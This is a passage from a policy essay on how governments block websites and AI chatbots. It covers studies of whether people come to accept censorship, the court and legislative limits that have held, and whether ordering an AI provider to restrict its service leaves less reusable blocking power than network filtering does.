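If normalisation happens, people who have seen many harmless things blocked should object less when the government blocks something important. Tony Zirui Yang tested a version of this in China for *Normalization of Censorship*, published in the Journal of Politics in 2025 and summarised in *Censoring the Small Stuff*. Most of the 28 million censored articles he examined had nothing to do with politically threatening subjects. In two survey experiments, he randomly assigned participants to see examples of either censored political material alone or both political and non-political censored material. Those who saw both expressed more support for censorship and for the regime.

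Yang's explanation is that censorship looks like routine cleanup when censors also remove trivial things. But Chinese participants may have answered the survey cautiously. Although random assignment makes the two groups equally cautious at the outset, evidence that censors watch everything could make people more cautious, and the survey could not distinguish that caution from support.

The experiment also differs from the situation that critics of democratic bans fear, in which a democracy adds a chatbot to a list of blocked pirate and gambling sites. It showed people two pictures of a system they had lived under for years. A closer test would show British or Spanish participants a history of blocked pirate sites and then ask about blocking a newspaper, but none of the prominent studies in this field has done this. Familiarity could also make people more resistant to blocking. Spaniards who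 lose access to lawful websites every football weekend have more experience complaining about blocks than most Europeans.

Political leaders may change opinions faster than habit does. In a 2026 experiment published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Matthew Hall, Tyler Leigh and Brittany Solomon studied 1,305 American adults, half of whom had voted for Donald Trump in 2024. *Trump’s anti-free speech rhetoric increases support for censorship among his voters* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. One group read statements in favour of restricting speech, adapted from remarks by Trump and two of his officials. Another read the same statements with the meaning reversed, and a control group read nothing. All participants then said whether the government should be allowed to censor media and individuals who attacked their own party.

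Trump voters who read the statements against free speech became more willing to allow censorship than those in the control group. Other participants became less willing. Attributing the statements to Trump rather than to an unnamed politician made no difference, perhaps because people recognised his style. The reversed statements, in favour of free speech, did not significantly change Trump voters' views.

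These results don't fit well with the idea that the public slowly gets used to blocking. Opinion moved in both directions after a few minutes' reading, so it could presumably move back, and the researchers did not measure how long the change lasted. The backlash would also make it harder to carry out a partisan block of a chatbot quietly. But a president mainly needs his own side's support to survive a controversial order. The more immediate danger may be that blocking an unpopular company becomes a party cause, and half the country stops asking whether the order was lawful.

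### Which limits have held

Court rulings against governments have the best record of limiting blocking powers, as in Utah and Pennsylvania, but they work only if officials obey them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia's blocking law in several cases in 2020, and Russia added more grounds for blocking the following year. A written definition has held in one important case, as the IWF's list still contains only child abuse images after two decades. But that definition limited only the charity's own list and had no effect on BT's filter. To prevent reuse, a democracy would have to specify in law what the blocking equipment may be used for and require a new vote in parliament for any other use.

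Secret blocking has a poor record. Lists of child abuse sites have to stay secret because publishing them would help abusers find the sites. That reason does not apply to an AI service whose name is already publicly known, so a government could publish the blocking order, the blocked addresses and the date each one was added. The Australian mistakes would have come to light much sooner if the regulator had had to do this.

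Elections helped in Germany because the opposition to the law was organised and the power was new. An expiry date can also force supporters of a power to win the argument again, without an election. The German law was due to expire at the end of 2012, but it was repealed first, so nobody learned whether parliament would have let it lapse. Renewal can become a formality, particularly if lawmakers hear evidence only from the agency using the power.

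### Whether an order to a provider leaves less behind

OpenAI itself blocked Italian users from ChatGPT in 2023, so Italian internet providers had no block to remove when it restored the service. The episode gave the state no equipment that a later government could use to silence a newspaper. In that sense, a withdrawal order, or an order that leads a company to geoblock, leaves the state with much less blocking capacity than a network block does.

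Ordering a company to restrict its own service leaves it able to refuse next time. Russia asked Google to remove 784,000 items in 2024, and Google complied with only a small fraction, according to OSW. Russian internet providers have no choice, since the state controls the filtering equipment in their networks. App stores fall in between. Under Russian pressure, Apple removed more than 100 VPN apps from its Russian store, while Google removed six. Both companies could already remove apps from one country's store, so a democratic order against a chatbot would not create a new capability. It might make them quicker to comply, but Google's conduct shows that a company can obey courts in one country and resist a regulator in another.

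Orders to AI providers still create powers that governments can reuse. The American action against Anthropic in June 2026 established that officials could use export controls to take a chatbot offline within hours, and they could rely on that interpretation again in the next dispute. Such a power costs nothing to maintain and needs no cooperation from internet providers, so by the cost argument it is easier to reuse than a filter, at least against American companies.

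A provider's own controls are more precise than a network filter, so they can stop a chatbot from making fake nudes without cutting off everyone else. But if a government later asked for the same controls to cover questions about a minister's finances, outsiders would have trouble noticing. OONI's volunteers can detect a blocked website, but their tests would show the chatbot loading normally even if it declined to answer. Researchers would have to ask it the same questions from several countries and compare the replies. A law could also require companies to publish each government demand for a restriction.

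Avoiding blocks at the network level also doesn't remove the pressure to act against VPNs. The proposals in Britain, Utah and Wisconsin all followed rules that apply to websites and don't require internet providers to filter anything. If a regulator made a chatbot company refuse users in one country, people would use VPNs to get around the restriction, and the same politicians would ask what to do about VPNs.
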